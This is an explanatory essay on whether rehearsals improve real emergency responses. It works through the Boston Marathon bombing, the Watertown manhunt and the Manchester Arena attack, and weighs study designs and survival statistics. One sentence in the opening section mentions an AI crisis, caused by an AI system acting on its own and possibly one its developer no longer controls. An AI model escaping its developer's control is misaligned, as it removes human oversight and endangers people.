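# Evidence that repeated exercising improved real emergency responses

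## What emergency exercises are and what would show that they work

An emergency exercise is a planned rehearsal of an emergency response. Hospitals, fire services, police forces, schools and governments hold exercises for fires, earthquakes, epidemics and terrorist attacks, events that most of their staff will face once in a career or never. Some exercises last an hour around a table, while others bring hundreds of people and their vehicles to an airfield for a day. Regulators often require them. Skryabina, Betts and colleagues explain in *The role of emergency preparedness exercises* (2020) that English hospitals must hold a communication exercise every six months, a discussion exercise every year, and both a live exercise and a command post exercise every three years.

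When a response goes well, officials often credit the rehearsals, as they did with the Boston hospitals after the 2013 Marathon bombing. This is a causal claim that the response would have gone worse without the exercises, and the evidence for it is thinner than the amount of exercising would suggest. Many studies show that people are better informed after an exercise, but few follow them into a real incident. The claim also matters for emergencies with which responders have little experience, such as an AI crisis, an emergency that an AI system causes by its own actions, including a system that its developer no longer controls.

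### Types of exercise

The US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) divides exercises into two types in its doctrine, the *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program* (2020). Participants talk in discussion-based exercises and act, usually in real time, in operations-based ones. Discussion-based exercises include seminars that introduce staff to a new plan, workshops in which neighbouring towns draft an agreement to lend each other ambulances, and games in which teams make decisions under fixed rules and deal with the consequences.

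The best known of these is the tabletop exercise, in which participants say what they would do while a facilitator moves a scenario forward. Exercise Elsa, held in Manchester on 22 March 2017, was typical. In it, 108 people from the region's health organisations, most of them commanders, talked through two simultaneous incidents with about 400 imaginary casualties. A tabletop exercise is cheap and can compress a long emergency into an afternoon. Participants are under little pressure, which helps them think, but the exercise doesn't show whether they could do what they said.

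A drill practises one specific action or function, usually within one organisation, such as a school fire drill. A functional exercise tests coordination between control rooms, usually without moving real vehicles or patients. Exercise Socrates, a week after Elsa, combined the two. Ambulance controllers shared out 187 imaginary casualties from an attack on Manchester airport among the region's hospitals, in real time, and hospital staff practised sorting and treating them. The organisers used the Emergo Train System, a kit in which figures on a board stand for patients and staff. Ratwatte, Skryabina and colleagues (2025) reviewed the literature in *Benefits of low-fidelity simulations like Emergo Train System (ETS)* and concluded that such simulations can give many of the learning benefits of a full-scale exercise, with much less cost and disruption.

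In a full-scale exercise, the most expensive type, several organisations deploy staff and equipment in real time. A common example is the airport crash exercise, in which fire engines and ambulances drive to a mock wreck, smoke machines run, and crews carry away volunteers with painted wounds.

Organisers can also run a no-notice exercise, in which they keep the date secret. Kyaw, Foote and colleagues (2026), in *Unannounced Drills Using Patient Actors to Evaluate Health Care Facility Readiness*, describe 73 such drills in New Jersey, New York and the US Virgin Islands between January and June 2026. An actor with one eye made up to look infected walked into a clinic or emergency department and complained of fever and a cough. When asked about contact with anyone ill, the actor mentioned trying to rescue a sick duck in Central Park. Staff were supposed to suspect avian influenza, put a mask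 on the patient and find an isolation room. They provided both the mask and the room in 44 of the 73 drills, or 60%. Among the drills that reached a clinician, the clinician wore all the recommended protective equipment in only a quarter.

### From exercise to correction

An exercise is one step in a cycle. In FEMA's version, an organisation writes a plan, finds the people and equipment it needs, trains the staff, holds an exercise, and then evaluates and improves. Evaluators compare what participants did with what the plan required. They write an after-action report setting out strengths, gaps and corrective steps, and managers are supposed to track each correction until it is complete. The next exercise then tests the corrected plan. Organisations also write after-action reports on real emergencies, so readers can compare the two kinds of report line by line.

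Skryabina and colleagues note that the same lessons keep emerging from exercises and real incidents, which suggests that organisations often write a lesson down without acting on it. An organisation can therefore exercise every year and still go into a disaster with the faults it found years before. The number of exercises it has held does not show whether it has fixed those faults.

### Three ways an exercise could help

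Exercises could improve a real response through three mechanisms, and FEMA names a version of each in its statement of what exercises are for. Each mechanism would leave different evidence, so it is useful to consider them separately.

Familiarity means that individuals know their role and have practised the actions. If familiarity helps, people who took part in an exercise should act faster, or make fewer mistakes, than colleagues in the same emergency who did not. The advantage should also shrink with time since the exercise. One member of staff who had taken part in an exercise before the Manchester Arena bombing of May 2017 told Skryabina and colleagues about panicking for a couple of minutes, finding the card that listed the role's tasks, and then falling "into training mode". The same person did not know whether the response would have gone as well six months after the exercise.

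The second mechanism is relationships, meaning that people in different organisations know, trust and can reach each other. Evidence of this would be someone using a contact in another organisation, such as a hospital manager who rings a police commander directly because the two shared a table at an exercise. Phone logs and message records can show that the call took place, but not that the exercise made it possible. People in the same city also meet at work, on committees and during earlier emergencies, so an investigator has to ask where the two first met.

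A tested plan is a written plan whose equipment and authority people have tried out and corrected. The evidence for this benefit is a change that someone made after an exercise and that responders then used in the real event. This is the easiest of the three to check, because plans carry dates and versions. Greater Manchester's scheme for sharing out casualties among hospitals was still in development when planners tried it in the Elsa and Socrates exercises, and the health service used it on the night of the bombing two months later. A tested plan can also help responders who never attended an exercise, whereas familiarity can help them only through colleagues.

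All three raise the question of transfer, which is whether people can use what they practised in a different situation. The duck drills are a small sign that they may not. When the actor arrived, staff asked about recent travel in 58 of the 73 drills, but about contact with sick or dead birds or other animals in only seven. Kyaw and colleagues suggest that screening routines written for travellers' illnesses had not yet been updated for a disease that a patient could catch in a city park.

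### How far up the ladder studies go

Researchers who evaluate training often use four levels of outcome that Donald Kirkpatrick, an American specialist in the evaluation of training, set out. Applied to an exercise, they run as follows:

1. Reaction: did the participants find the exercise useful?
2. Learning: did they gain knowledge, skill or confidence?
3. Behaviour: did they act differently afterwards in their real work?
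4. Results: did the organisation do better, for instance by treating patients sooner or losing fewer of them?

Only behaviour and results show directly whether exercises improve real responses, and most studies measure neither. *Technology-enhanced training for prehospital mass-casualty incident preparedness* (Saouli, AlRahma and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 28 studies of training for mass-casualty incidents, events with more injured people than local services can treat in their normal way. Seventeen of the studies measured reactions and 20 measured learning. One measured behaviour, which the reviewers defined to include conduct in a simulation where real events were too rare to observe. None measured results. The review covers only virtual reality, computer games and similar tools for ambulance and medical staff, but studies of more conventional exercises show a similar pattern.

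The reason is mostly practical. An organiser can measure reactions with a questionnaire at the end of the exercise. After tabletop exercises on a respiratory pandemic, more than 85% of participants in Cook Islands and Mongolia agreed that they were better prepared for a future health emergency, according to *Preparing for the next respiratory pathogen pandemic*. Measuring learning requires tests before and after the exercise, and the tests are often poor. *Preparing medical students for a pandemic*, a review of disaster courses, covers 16 studies that measured knowledge before and after the course, none of which used a validated measure. To observe behaviour, a researcher needs a real emergency soon after the exercise and a record of who did what. To measure results, the researcher must also estimate how many people would have died without the exercise.

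In 14 of the 25 completed studies that Saouli and colleagues reviewed, researchers scored trainees against an outside standard as they applied their knowledge in a realistic simulation. This is much better than asking people how they feel, but it still measures performance in a rehearsal rather than a real emergency.

### Why credit is hard to assign

Major emergencies are rare, which makes it hard to show that exercises work. A city may have one bombing in a generation, and nobody can observe how the same response would have gone without the exercises. Comparing two disasters is of limited help because they differ in the number of injured, the time of day, the distance to hospital and luck. Skryabina and colleagues could study the Manchester attack only because two exercises happened to take place within about two months of it.

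Funding also makes it hard to isolate the effect of exercises. Hermann writes in *The Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program*, an article for fire officers, that federal grants pay for most major exercises in the United States. An organisation that is rich or good at winning grants probably also has more staff, newer equipment and managers who take disasters seriously, any of which could produce a better response. This is a persistent problem for studies that use the number of exercises to predict performance. Rules like the English ones, which require every hospital to exercise, leave no unrehearsed hospital for comparison. Facilities that volunteer for exercises also differ from those that don't. The facilities in the duck drills had chosen to take part, and Kyaw and colleagues could not say how many had been invited.

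The evidence about exercises often comes from the people who ran them. *Enhancing the design, conduct and evaluation of public health emergency preparedness exercises* (Chambers, Khan and colleagues, 2025) found 15 studies that met its criteria. Ten of these described and evaluated one exercise each, largely through participant surveys and the reflections of the exercise's own developers. The researcher's role was among the items the studies reported worst. People who run an exercise know it best, so their account of what happened deserves weight, but their view of whether it saved lives deserves less. Even Skryabina and colleagues, who were more careful than most, disclose that three of the five authors worked for the emergency response department of Public Health England, the national public health agency, when the exercises took place, though not on the teams that delivered them.

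Good outcomes are also more likely to be written up. Skryabina and colleagues say openly that publicising the effects of exercises can sustain interest in exercise programmes, which is a respectable motive but also a source of bias. It is hard to know how much this skews the published record. Public inquiries counter the bias by examining the worst failures in detail, and they can question people who would rather not talk. The responses most likely to be missing from the record are those in which a well-rehearsed service performed neither very well nor badly.

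### Which designs deserve more trust

Testimony is the weakest design. *Using exercises to improve public health preparedness* reports that countries that had exercised together told researchers this improved their response to the 2009 influenza pandemic. They may be right, but a country that had gained nothing could easily have said the same. Documents are better evidence. If a dated plan shows a change after an exercise, and the log of the real event shows responders using that change, then the exercise did at least alter the response, though whether it helped is still a matter of judgement.

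Comparisons provide stronger evidence. A researcher can compare responders to the same emergency who had and had not exercised, as Skryabina and colleagues did with 36 participants and 50 non-participants, nearly all from Manchester. Both groups face the same disaster, but keener staff may have signed up for the exercise. Some of the Manchester staff who had missed the exercises also relied on colleagues who had attended, so a real benefit could reach both groups and not show up in the comparison. Comparisons across many organisations avoid this spillover, but differences in wealth can distort the results. A before-and-after study of the same organisation holds wealth and leadership roughly steady, but it is reliable only if little else changes and the test stays the same. The test changed between New York's rounds of unannounced drills. *Assessment of Hospital Emergency Department Response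 to Potentially Infectious Diseases* (Foote, Styles and Quinn, 2017) reported that staff masked and isolated the patient in 78% of drills, against 60% in 2026. But the actors in the earlier drills described measles or Middle East respiratory syndrome with a matching travel history, and they visited only emergency departments, so the drop does not show that performance declined. A before-and-after study is considerably stronger if it also measures a group that did not exercise over the same period.

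Randomised trials are the strongest design because assigning exercises by chance prevents wealth or enthusiasm from determining who takes part. Six of the 28 studies that Saouli and colleagues reviewed were randomised. *Training Nurses for Disasters*, another review, includes a trial with 100 nurses in Taiwan in which a two-day course improved readiness for up to 12 weeks. But a trial that measures only readiness, however well designed, doesn't show whether exercising improves real responses or patients' survival.

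Nobody has run the ideal trial because mass-casualty incidents are too rare, as some invented but plausible numbers show. Suppose a hospital has one such incident every twenty years, and researchers randomly assign 200 hospitals to exercise heavily or hardly at all. They would collect about ten incidents a year, five in each group, ranging from a coach crash to a bomb, and would need decades to detect anything short of an enormous effect. Severe bleeding and other crises in childbirth, however, recur often enough on the same ward to count, and *Simulation-Based Training in Emergency Obstetric Care in Sub-Saharan and Central Africa* lists studies that did reach Kirkpatrick's results level.

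## The Boston hospitals after the 2013 Marathon bombing

On the afternoon of Monday 15 April 2013, two homemade bombs exploded in the crowd near the finish line of the Boston Marathon. They killed three people at the scene and injured 264 others by the state's count, or 282 by the city's. Sixteen survivors lost limbs. Every patient who reached a hospital lived, and officials soon credited years of planning and exercises. Boston had exercised a great deal, but reviewers recorded mistakes as well as successes in that week's response, including mistakes in tasks that responders had rehearsed.

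### The first hour

The Commonwealth of Massachusetts' *After Action Report for the Response to the 2013 Boston Marathon Bombings* (2014) has the fullest timeline, though many of its times are approximate. State and local agencies compiled the report with a contractor, who interviewed more than 150 people.

The first bomb went off at 2:49 pm, and the second followed 13 seconds later, 180 yards up the course. The Alpha tent, where volunteer doctors, nurses and paramedics were treating runners, stood just past the finish line, and sixteen ambulances were waiting nearby. Some volunteers ran out to the injured while others moved the runners aside to make room. Boston Emergency Medical Services (Boston EMS), the city's ambulance service, briefly held its crews in place until commanders knew where the bombs had exploded. At 2:55 the service asked private ambulance companies for help over a dedicated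 radio channel, and nine of them committed another 73 ambulances.

The tent became the collecting point for casualties. Helpers carried the worst injured down its centre aisle to ambulances at the back, while a volunteer kept telling people over the loudspeakers to keep the aisle clear. The second bomb site was harder to reach because crowds were fleeing and interlocking metal barriers lined the road. Police officers, firefighters and spectators gave most of the first aid there, and a police wagon took one critical patient away. Many of the injured were bleeding heavily, and responders without tourniquets made them from belts and shirts.

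The first ambulance left for Massachusetts General Hospital at 2:58 p.m., and the last critical patient left at 3:37, 48 minutes after the first explosion. *Why Was Boston Strong?* (Leonard, Cole and colleagues, 2014), a Harvard study based on interviews with senior commanders, gives a much shorter time of 22 minutes for clearing the seriously injured from the site, possibly because it counts only the street and not the medical tent. Ambulances carried 118 people, and ambulance staff classed 60 patients as critical.

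Boston EMS put loading officers at both bomb sites and behind the tent to decide where each ambulance should go. They spread the patients over nine hospitals. Brigham and Women's Hospital took the most, 23, about a fifth of the total. An even split of the critical patients would have given each hospital fewer than seven.

The hospitals received a warning by radio and email at 2:53, five minutes before the first ambulance left. Many had already opened their emergency operations centres, at least in part, for the race, and state officials had been counting their free beds since the morning. Managers kept staff who were due to go home and called in others. One trauma director told Leonard and colleagues that he had divided his emergency department into "micro-sites", small areas where each team could concentrate on one patient as on an ordinary day. No trauma centre reported a shortage of staff,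 and doctors almost never had to make one patient wait for another.

In one near miss, nobody told the hospitals that air monitors at the finish line had found no chemical or radioactive contamination. The monitors had shown this by 2:54, and commanders at the scene knew by 3:00. Doctors had to guess whether to decontaminate the wounded before treating them. Each hospital decided against it, partly because the injuries were too severe to wait and partly because they had heard no warning, which suggested that the air was clean. They were right, and decontaminating first would have delayed surgery for people who were bleeding to death.

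### What Boston had rehearsed

The marathon course runs through eight cities and towns. Their police, fire and ambulance services start planning together each January and finish with a tabletop exercise. The 2012 scenario was a collapsed grandstand at the finish line with mass casualties, which is close to what happened a year later. The Commonwealth of Massachusetts notes that the first response to the bombs resembled the one participants had worked through in the exercise.

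DHS's *Boston One Year Later*, a review by the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS), adds several more exercises to the list. The main ones were these:

| When | Exercise | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| March 2011 | Workshop on a 24-hour scenario of simultaneous attacks, like those in Mumbai in 2008 | More than 200 people from police, emergency management and private companies |
| 2012 | Exercise of a plan for coordinating the region in a catastrophe | Agencies across metropolitan Boston |
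| Every year | Marathon tabletop exercise | Commanders from the host towns and state agencies |
| Every year | Urban Shield, a 24-hour full-scale exercise that had included terrorist attacks with mass casualties | Nine cities and towns, with police, fire, ambulance and hospital staff |

Hospitals also held their own drills. Brigham and Women's reported 78 large ones before the bombing. Massachusetts General reported 150 training exercises in five years, or about one every 12 days, though most were short sessions. These totals don't measure how many of the staff on duty on 15 April had taken part, how often, or how recently.

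Massachusetts General also reported changing its disaster plan after advisers from Israel, where hospitals had long experience of bombings, watched its drills. This is more useful than a count of drills because it links the drills to a correction in the plan, but it doesn't show that the correction changed how doctors treated the marathon patients.

The best-documented correction to the marathon's medical plan came from a real emergency rather than an exercise. The temperature at the 2012 race reached 87°F (about 31°C). According to figures from the city's Office of Public Health Preparedness in *2013 Boston Marathon ESF-8 Health & Medical Operations* (2013), medical staff dealt with 2,181 cases, up from 1,324 the year before, and hospitals received 260 patients, up from 87. ("ESF-8" is the federal label for health and medical services in an emergency.) The organisers responded by equipping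 the tents to treat more people on the course, and a year later staff in the Alpha tent used that capacity to treat bomb victims.

In 2010 DHS staff assessed the communications used for the Boston Marathon and recommended that all the emergency services plan them together. City officials adopted the recommendation for 2013 and had a coordinator trained, who worked on the day of the bombing. The plan had improved, but the Commonwealth of Massachusetts found that commanders made little use of the shared channel because some services did not know the plan and went back to their own radio networks.

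### Who credited the exercises

All the reviewers thought preparation had helped, but they described its role differently. The city's Office of Public Health Preparedness called the survival of every transported patient a testament to years of coordinated planning, and listed exercises second to planning. The Commonwealth of Massachusetts attributed the survival directly to rapid triage (sorting patients by urgency), transport and treatment. It listed joint exercises as a separate good practice, and many of the agencies it consulted said the Urban Shield exercises had directly helped.

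DHS made the strongest claim for exercises and had the most at stake. It had given Massachusetts more than $943 million in grants since 2002, including nearly $370 million for the Boston area, and it concluded that these investments had increased the city's ability to respond. It was in effect judging its own spending, based on discussions with its own leaders and field staff.

Leonard and colleagues were further from the events and gave the longest list of causes. They credited planning, relationships, formal coordination, drills and exercises, and experience of real events. They also allowed for luck and for advantages particular to Boston. But they relied mainly on senior commanders, who had attended the exercises and then run the response. Commanders can explain how they found each other and made decisions, but they are less able to judge whether nurses who had attended drills worked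 faster than nurses who had attended none.

Of the three mechanisms, relationships get the most support from these accounts. Senior officers looked for their counterparts on the street after the explosions, formed pairs, and joined other pairs until they had a joint command, which moved into a nearby hotel within 40 minutes. The Commonwealth of Massachusetts reported that leaders could arrange much of the help they needed with a few calls or conversations. Rear Admiral Daniel Abel of the Coast Guard told DHS that relationships cannot be "surged" in a crisis. However, these officers had also met while planning marathons and other public events and responding to earlier incidents, so exercises were only one source of the relationships.

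### Where rehearsed tasks failed

Patient tracking is the failure hardest to reconcile with the claim that the exercises improved the response. Boston had an electronic system for following patients from the scene to the hospital, and one of Urban Shield's stated goals was to assess how well ambulance crews and hospitals could use it. On 15 April, tracking broke down at the scene because the volunteers who helped with it had to evacuate and ambulances left before anyone could enter the patients' details. Emergency departments also fell behind as they rushed people into surgery. Hospital managers resorted to periodically sending patient information to a city coordination centre, while relatives contacted one organisation after another.

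Most of the first ambulance staff arrived on foot or by golf cart without triage tags, the labels that show how urgently a patient needs treatment. They quickly sorted patients and moved them out, and several hospitals then had trouble identifying and tracking the arrivals. Massachusetts recommended more training and exercises with the tags, although Urban Shield had already included mass-casualty triage.

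The crews skipped the tagging they had practised and kept to their everyday work of stopping bleeding and driving patients to hospital. They had good reason, since someone with a severed artery needs a surgeon more than a label, and the missing tags did not hinder treatment. But their reliance on everyday work makes it harder to argue that the exercises explain their speed.

The city's own scoring also casts some doubt on the idea that exercises were the main source of the good performance. The Office of Public Health Preparedness made 154 observations about the health response and classed 83 of them as areas for improvement. In "medical surge", the handling of a sudden rush of patients, seven of the 12 observations were strengths, compared with only two of 13 in information sharing. Boston's surgeons and paramedics treated serious injuries all year round, whereas agencies had to exchange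 information on this scale only in a disaster. Exercises might have been expected to help most with the tasks that staff could practise nowhere else.

Some problems arose in areas that the exercises had apparently missed. Hospitals feared further attacks and wanted to search ambulances and visitors, but they generally had no procedure or trained staff for this, so they improvised. Surgeons ran short of amputation and vascular kits and had to borrow from neighbouring hospitals. The joint command had no equipped room ready and spent its first hours looking for space and telephone lines in the hotel.

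### The police in Watertown

The second half of the week allows a comparison within the same city. Late on Thursday 18 April the bombers, two brothers, shot dead a police officer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and hijacked a car. Police traced the car to Watertown, a town just west of Boston, where a gunfight began at about 12:44 am on Friday. One brother died and the other escaped on foot. Police searched for him until the evening.

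More than 2,500 officers converged on the town within 12 hours, many without being asked. Nobody took charge of the car park where they assembled, so most received no briefing or task, and some left to join in when they heard something on the radio. During the gunfight, late arrivals fired towards the scene without a clear target. Shortly afterwards, an officer shot at an unmarked police truck with two colleagues inside. When police found the surviving brother in a boat in a garden, one officer fired without authority and the others followed, believing the suspect was shooting at them.

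The two days differed most clearly in how the police parked. On Monday the Boston police repeatedly told officers by radio to keep the roads open, and the ambulances got through. On Friday nobody gave that instruction, and officers left their cars blocking the road. This delayed both an ambulance carrying a critically wounded policeman and cars that might have chased the fleeing brother.

The marathon and Watertown responses drew on many of the same police forces and the same history of exercises, so the exercises alone cannot explain why the marathon response went so much better. Leonard and colleagues attribute much of the difference to the kind of event. The marathon was a "fixed" event, so its commanders had decided months earlier who would stand where, and on the day they only had to redirect an organisation that was already running. In Watertown, commanders had to build one from nothing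 in the middle of the night. This suggests that Monday's success owed a lot to the organisation already in place for the race.

Some officers in Watertown performed well, however. Regional tactical teams, which had been patrolling Boston since the bombing, brought their command structure with them and searched the area house by house in an orderly way. Senior commanders again formed a joint command quickly. On Monday, bomb disposal technicians from a dozen agencies had also divided up the suspicious bags without trouble, which the Commonwealth of Massachusetts attributes to similar training and to earlier work together in exercises and real incidents. The confusion was worst among officers who had come individually and were working beside strangers. This is reasonable evidence that working together beforehand helps, though the teams also had leaders and clear orders, which would have helped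 them anyway.

Practice would also have helped in Watertown. The first officers to meet the bombers had rifles locked into mounts in their cars and could not get them out. They rarely used the rifles and had little experience removing them. The Commonwealth of Massachusetts recommended that officers practise this at least once a week, a drill that takes a few minutes and involves no other agency.

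### Other reasons why patients survived

Boston had several advantages on 15 April that did not come from exercises. The bombs exploded close to a change of shift, so the hospitals had two sets of staff. It was a state holiday, so traffic was light and the hospitals had few or no planned operations. Some of the people who gave first aid had treated blast wounds in Iraq or Afghanistan.

Boston also has an unusual concentration of trauma centres. Leonard and colleagues count eight at the highest level, five for adults and three for children, all within a few miles of the finish line. Two of the children's centres belong to hospitals also on the adult list, so there were six sites. Ambulance crews could therefore spread serious cases widely and still deliver each within minutes. In a city with one trauma centre, crews would have had to take most of the 60 critical patients there or drive some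 of them much further.

The medical staff at the finish line were another advantage. The Boston Athletic Association, which organises the race, recruits them every year and stations ambulances beside them, mostly with heat and exhaustion in mind. Their presence was due to this routine planning, not to luck or exercises. An organiser that made the same arrangements without holding a tabletop exercise would have had most of the same capacity at 2:49 p.m.

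Exercises could still have affected how well people used that capacity. Volunteers in the Alpha tent switched from treating dehydrated runners to treating amputations within minutes, ambulance crews obeyed an order to hold back, and loading officers didn't send everyone to the nearest hospital. Commanders who had talked through a grandstand collapse in a tabletop exercise the year before may have made these decisions faster. But that exercise was for commanders, so the volunteers in the tent could have benefited only through them. The volunteers' own preparation was mostly their medical training.

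The policeman wounded in Watertown is a small test of the other advantages. He was shot in the middle of the night, with no race under way and no shift change. His ambulance crew took him to the closest hospital, Mount Auburn, which was not a trauma centre, and surgeons there saved his life. One patient proves very little, but American emergency departments do save people with terrible wounds on ordinary nights. The question for Boston is whether saving all of the hospitals' bombing patients at once was so unlikely that it needs a special explanation.

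### How surprising were zero deaths?

If each of *n* patients has the same chance *p* of dying, and one patient's death doesn't affect another's, the probability that nobody dies is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If 20 of the Boston patients were in real danger and each had a 5% risk of dying, the probability of no deaths would be 0.95²⁰, or 36%. With a 10% risk, it would be 12%. Having no deaths would be quite likely at the lower risk and not extraordinary at the higher one.

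Published death rates from other bombings are higher. After the London bombings of July 2005, three of the 20 critically injured patients taken to hospital died, or 15%, according to a report in *The Lancet*. At the hospital closest to the Madrid train bombings of March 2004, five of 29 critically injured patients died, or 17%. The chance of no deaths among 20 patients would be about 4% at the London rate and 2% at the Madrid rate. By this standard Boston did very well, since about three deaths would have been expected.

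But the London and Madrid death rates are probably too high for Boston. Those bombs exploded on trains and, in London, a bus, where the walls reflect the blast and cause severe lung and head injuries. The Boston bombs lay on the ground outdoors, and many of the worst wounds were to the legs. People with such wounds die mainly from bleeding, which a tourniquet can stop long enough for a surgeon to operate. A 5% risk of death with good care is plausible.

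The probability of no deaths depends as much on the number of patients as on the risk to each. If all 60 patients classed as critical had a 5% risk of dying, that probability would fall to about 5%. But crews at the scene tend to class patients as critical when in doubt. In London they sent 55 people to hospital as urgent cases, of whom 20 were critically injured. The same proportion in Boston would be about 22 of the 60, so 20 is a fair guess.

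If Boston's exercises had halved the risk of death from 10% to 5%, an outcome with no deaths among the 20 patients would be about three times as likely with the exercises as without them (36% against 12%). The survival of every patient is a fine achievement by the people who treated them, but it is only modest evidence for the exercises. It is equally strong evidence for anything else that could have halved the risk, such as the doctors at the finish line or the empty operating theatres. Zero deaths among 20 patients is also compatible with a true risk of anywhere up to about 14%, on the usual 95% standard.

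The formula also slightly overstates how surprising the result was. Patients in one city on one afternoon share the same traffic, blood supply and surgeons, so their chances rise and fall together. For a given average risk, this makes both very good and very bad days more common than the formula implies.

### The same claim after other attacks

Preparation received similar credit after three other attacks. In September 2012 a man shot colleagues at a sign company in Minneapolis after losing his job. Police, fire and ambulance services there had spent four years developing a joint method for entering a building early, assessing the victims and getting them out. Responders who described the case in a medical journal credited this method with exceptionally fast transport to hospital. Transport time is better evidence than survival, because the method was meant to shorten it and it can be logged.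 However, these responders had helped to develop the method.

Of these cities, Paris had rehearsed most recently before its attack. On the morning of 13 November 2015, ambulance doctors practised for shootings at multiple sites. Later that day, gunmen and suicide bombers killed 130 people across the city. The doctors who led the medical response wrote in *The Lancet* that only four of 302 injured patients had died in hospital, about 1%. That rate is low, but it excludes the many badly wounded people who died before an ambulance could reach them. The 302 also include people with lighter injuries, so the rate isn't comparable with the London and Madrid figures for critical patients.

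In San Bernardino, California, two attackers killed 14 people at a county health department gathering on 2 December 2015. That morning, the city's police tactical team was training for such an attack a few miles away. Mike Madden, the lieutenant who arrived first, said afterwards that his training had tried to reproduce the noise and confusion he found inside. His account is credible, but it is only evidence that training made the scene more familiar. Some of the staff in the building had been through so many drills that they first mistook the shooting for another one, and some Paris doctors made the same mistake when they were called on the evening of the attacks there.

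## Manchester Arena, 2017: rehearsed hospitals and rehearsed police

The Boston police did well on one day and badly later in the same week, whereas the emergency response in Manchester had both successes and failures in a single night. At 10:31 pm on 22 May 2017 a suicide bomber killed 22 people in the City Room, the foyer of Manchester Arena, as a crowd of 14,000, many of them children and teenagers, was leaving a pop concert. Police later estimated that 237 others had physical injuries and that 111 of them needed hospital care, according to the report of the Manchester Arena Inquiry (2022), a public inquiry chaired by the former judge Sir John Saunders.

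The region's hospitals had practised for this kind of attack less than nine weeks earlier, and by most accounts they coped well. Greater Manchester Police had reportedly held more than 100 relevant exercises in the previous two years. Yet the police, ambulance and fire services failed to work together at the scene, and they had failed in much the same way in an exercise a year earlier.

### A draft plan and two exercises

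If ambulance crews take every patient to the nearest hospital, they can overwhelm it while other hospitals have empty beds. Health planners in Greater Manchester were drafting a mass casualty distribution plan to prevent this. It set in advance how many patients each hospital would take at the start of an incident, and of which kinds, so that the worst injured would go somewhere able to treat them. The plan could work only if each hospital could handle its share, and at least one hospital worried that its number was too high.

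Planners tested the draft in Exercises Elsa and Socrates in March 2017. In Elsa, the tabletop exercise, commanders talked through using it for casualties who included children and people with burns. The organisers wanted to help them get to know the plan and to find out whether their organisations would comply with it. In Socrates, ambulance controllers divided the victims of an imaginary suicide bombing and gun attack among hospitals according to their agreed capacity, and sent the patients' details ahead. Each hospital then tested its own major incident plan on the patients it received.

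The people Skryabina and colleagues interviewed said the main lesson of Socrates was that hospitals could manage the casualty numbers in the plan for the first two hours of an incident. This was a real test, because the exercise could have shown that they couldn't. Staff also found faults and corrected some of them before May. For example, they fixed several simple problems in the supply of blood, and one hospital gave its radiologists a larger part in its major incident plan.

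The North West Ambulance Service activated the draft on the night of the bombing, and the inquiry concluded that it worked well. Casualties went to the hospitals best equipped for their injuries, where staff were waiting for them. Controllers did not have to ring each hospital to ask how many patients it could accept, which one interviewee said saved a lot of time.

The tested plan has the firmest support of the three mechanisms here. The evidence linking the exercises to the plan's success is weakest on the decision to use it. One interviewee said that nobody would have chosen an unfinished plan without the confidence that Socrates had given them. This person supplied four of the paper's 17 interview quotations, including the only one about that decision. The claim is plausible, but controllers with no better plan might have used the draft anyway. A good spread of patients also doesn't always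 require fixed numbers. Boston's loading officers divided theirs among nine hospitals by deciding ambulance by ambulance.

The exercises also happened to resemble the attack closely. Socrates involved a bomb, gunshot wounds and injured children. The real bomb was packed with about 3,000 pieces of metal, which caused wounds much like those from bullets, and it injured many children. Fewer people needed hospital care than in the exercise. Hospitals therefore hardly had to adapt what they had practised, so their response is little evidence of how the same staff would have handled a chemical leak.

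### The survey of health staff

The plan's success doesn't show whether people who had attended the exercises performed better than those who had not. Skryabina and colleagues investigated this with an anonymous online survey, open from August to December 2017. They invited health staff who had responded to any of three attacks that year, at Manchester Arena, Westminster Bridge and London Bridge. Of the 86 people who replied, 79 had worked on the Manchester response.

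Of the 36 who had taken part in a recent exercise, 20 had attended only Socrates, five only Elsa, eight both, and three an exercise in London. The 36 were similar in age, job and experience to the 50 who had not exercised. The researchers compared the two groups on 18 primary measures, which covered training, roles, communication, equipment and the quality of the response, and asked both groups about their organisations' major incident plans. The table gives a selection of the results. A higher score is better, and the p-value is the probability of seeing a gap at least that large if the groups did not really differ.

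| Measure | Exercised | Not exercised | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| How well training had prepared them personally | 3.61 | 3.06 | 0.001 |
| Effectiveness of their own response | 4.06 | 3.94 | 0.51 |
| Clear about their main role | 92% | 90% | 0.79 |
| Their organisation's command, control and coordination | 4.33 | 4.30 | 0.86 |
| Their organisation's communication with outsiders | 3.42 | 3.64 | 0.41 |
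| Followed the major incident plan | 79% | 79% | 0.79 |
| Had practised that plan in the past three years | 89% | 46% | below 0.001 |

Only the first row shows a clear difference among the 18 primary measures. (The last two rows come from separate questions about plans, which fewer people answered.) That difference is too strong to dismiss as luck. With 18 independent comparisons at the usual 5% threshold, there is about a 60% chance of finding at least one difference by luck alone, but the p-value here is below 0.0028, the 5% threshold divided by 18.

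The difference is harder to interpret. People who had attended an extra day of training said their training had prepared them better, but they would probably have said so after any competent exercise, whether or not it changed what they did on the night.

On the measure closest to performance, people's ratings of their own response, the exercised group was ahead by 0.12 of a point. From the published averages and spreads, the true gap could plausibly lie anywhere from a quarter of a point in favour of those who had not exercised to nearly half a point in favour of those who had. The survey was too small to detect a modest benefit, so it does not show that the exercises made no difference to performance. The authors also thought that their four-point scale may have been too coarse to separate experienced staff. (Several of the averages exceed four, so some of the questions must have used a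 longer scale.)

People who had exercised were, however, more likely to report that their organisation had found limitations in its plan after the attack (86% against 64%) and to understand how it would deal with them (89% against 62%). This could be because exercises teach people to look for faults in a plan. It could also reflect who goes to exercises, since an emergency planning officer is more likely than a theatre nurse to hear what happens to the plan afterwards.

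Skryabina and colleagues asked participants whether the exercise had made a difference to their ability to respond. Twenty-four of the 28 who had attended Socrates said it had, compared with five of the 13 who had attended Elsa. These figures appear to favour acting out a response over talking it through, but the difference was smaller among the eight people who attended both exercises and were best placed to compare them. Five of them credited Socrates and three credited Elsa. Elsa was also mainly for commanders, while most survey respondents had worked in operational roles, for which Socrates was the closer rehearsal.

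### "Strong objective evidence"

Skryabina and colleagues conclude that their study provides "strong objective evidence" that training and the development of services through exercises improved the response, with benefits at all four of Kirkpatrick's levels, including results. These are large claims for a study whose evidence of better results is what staff reported in a survey and interviews. It contains no timings, patient records or observer's account of who did what.

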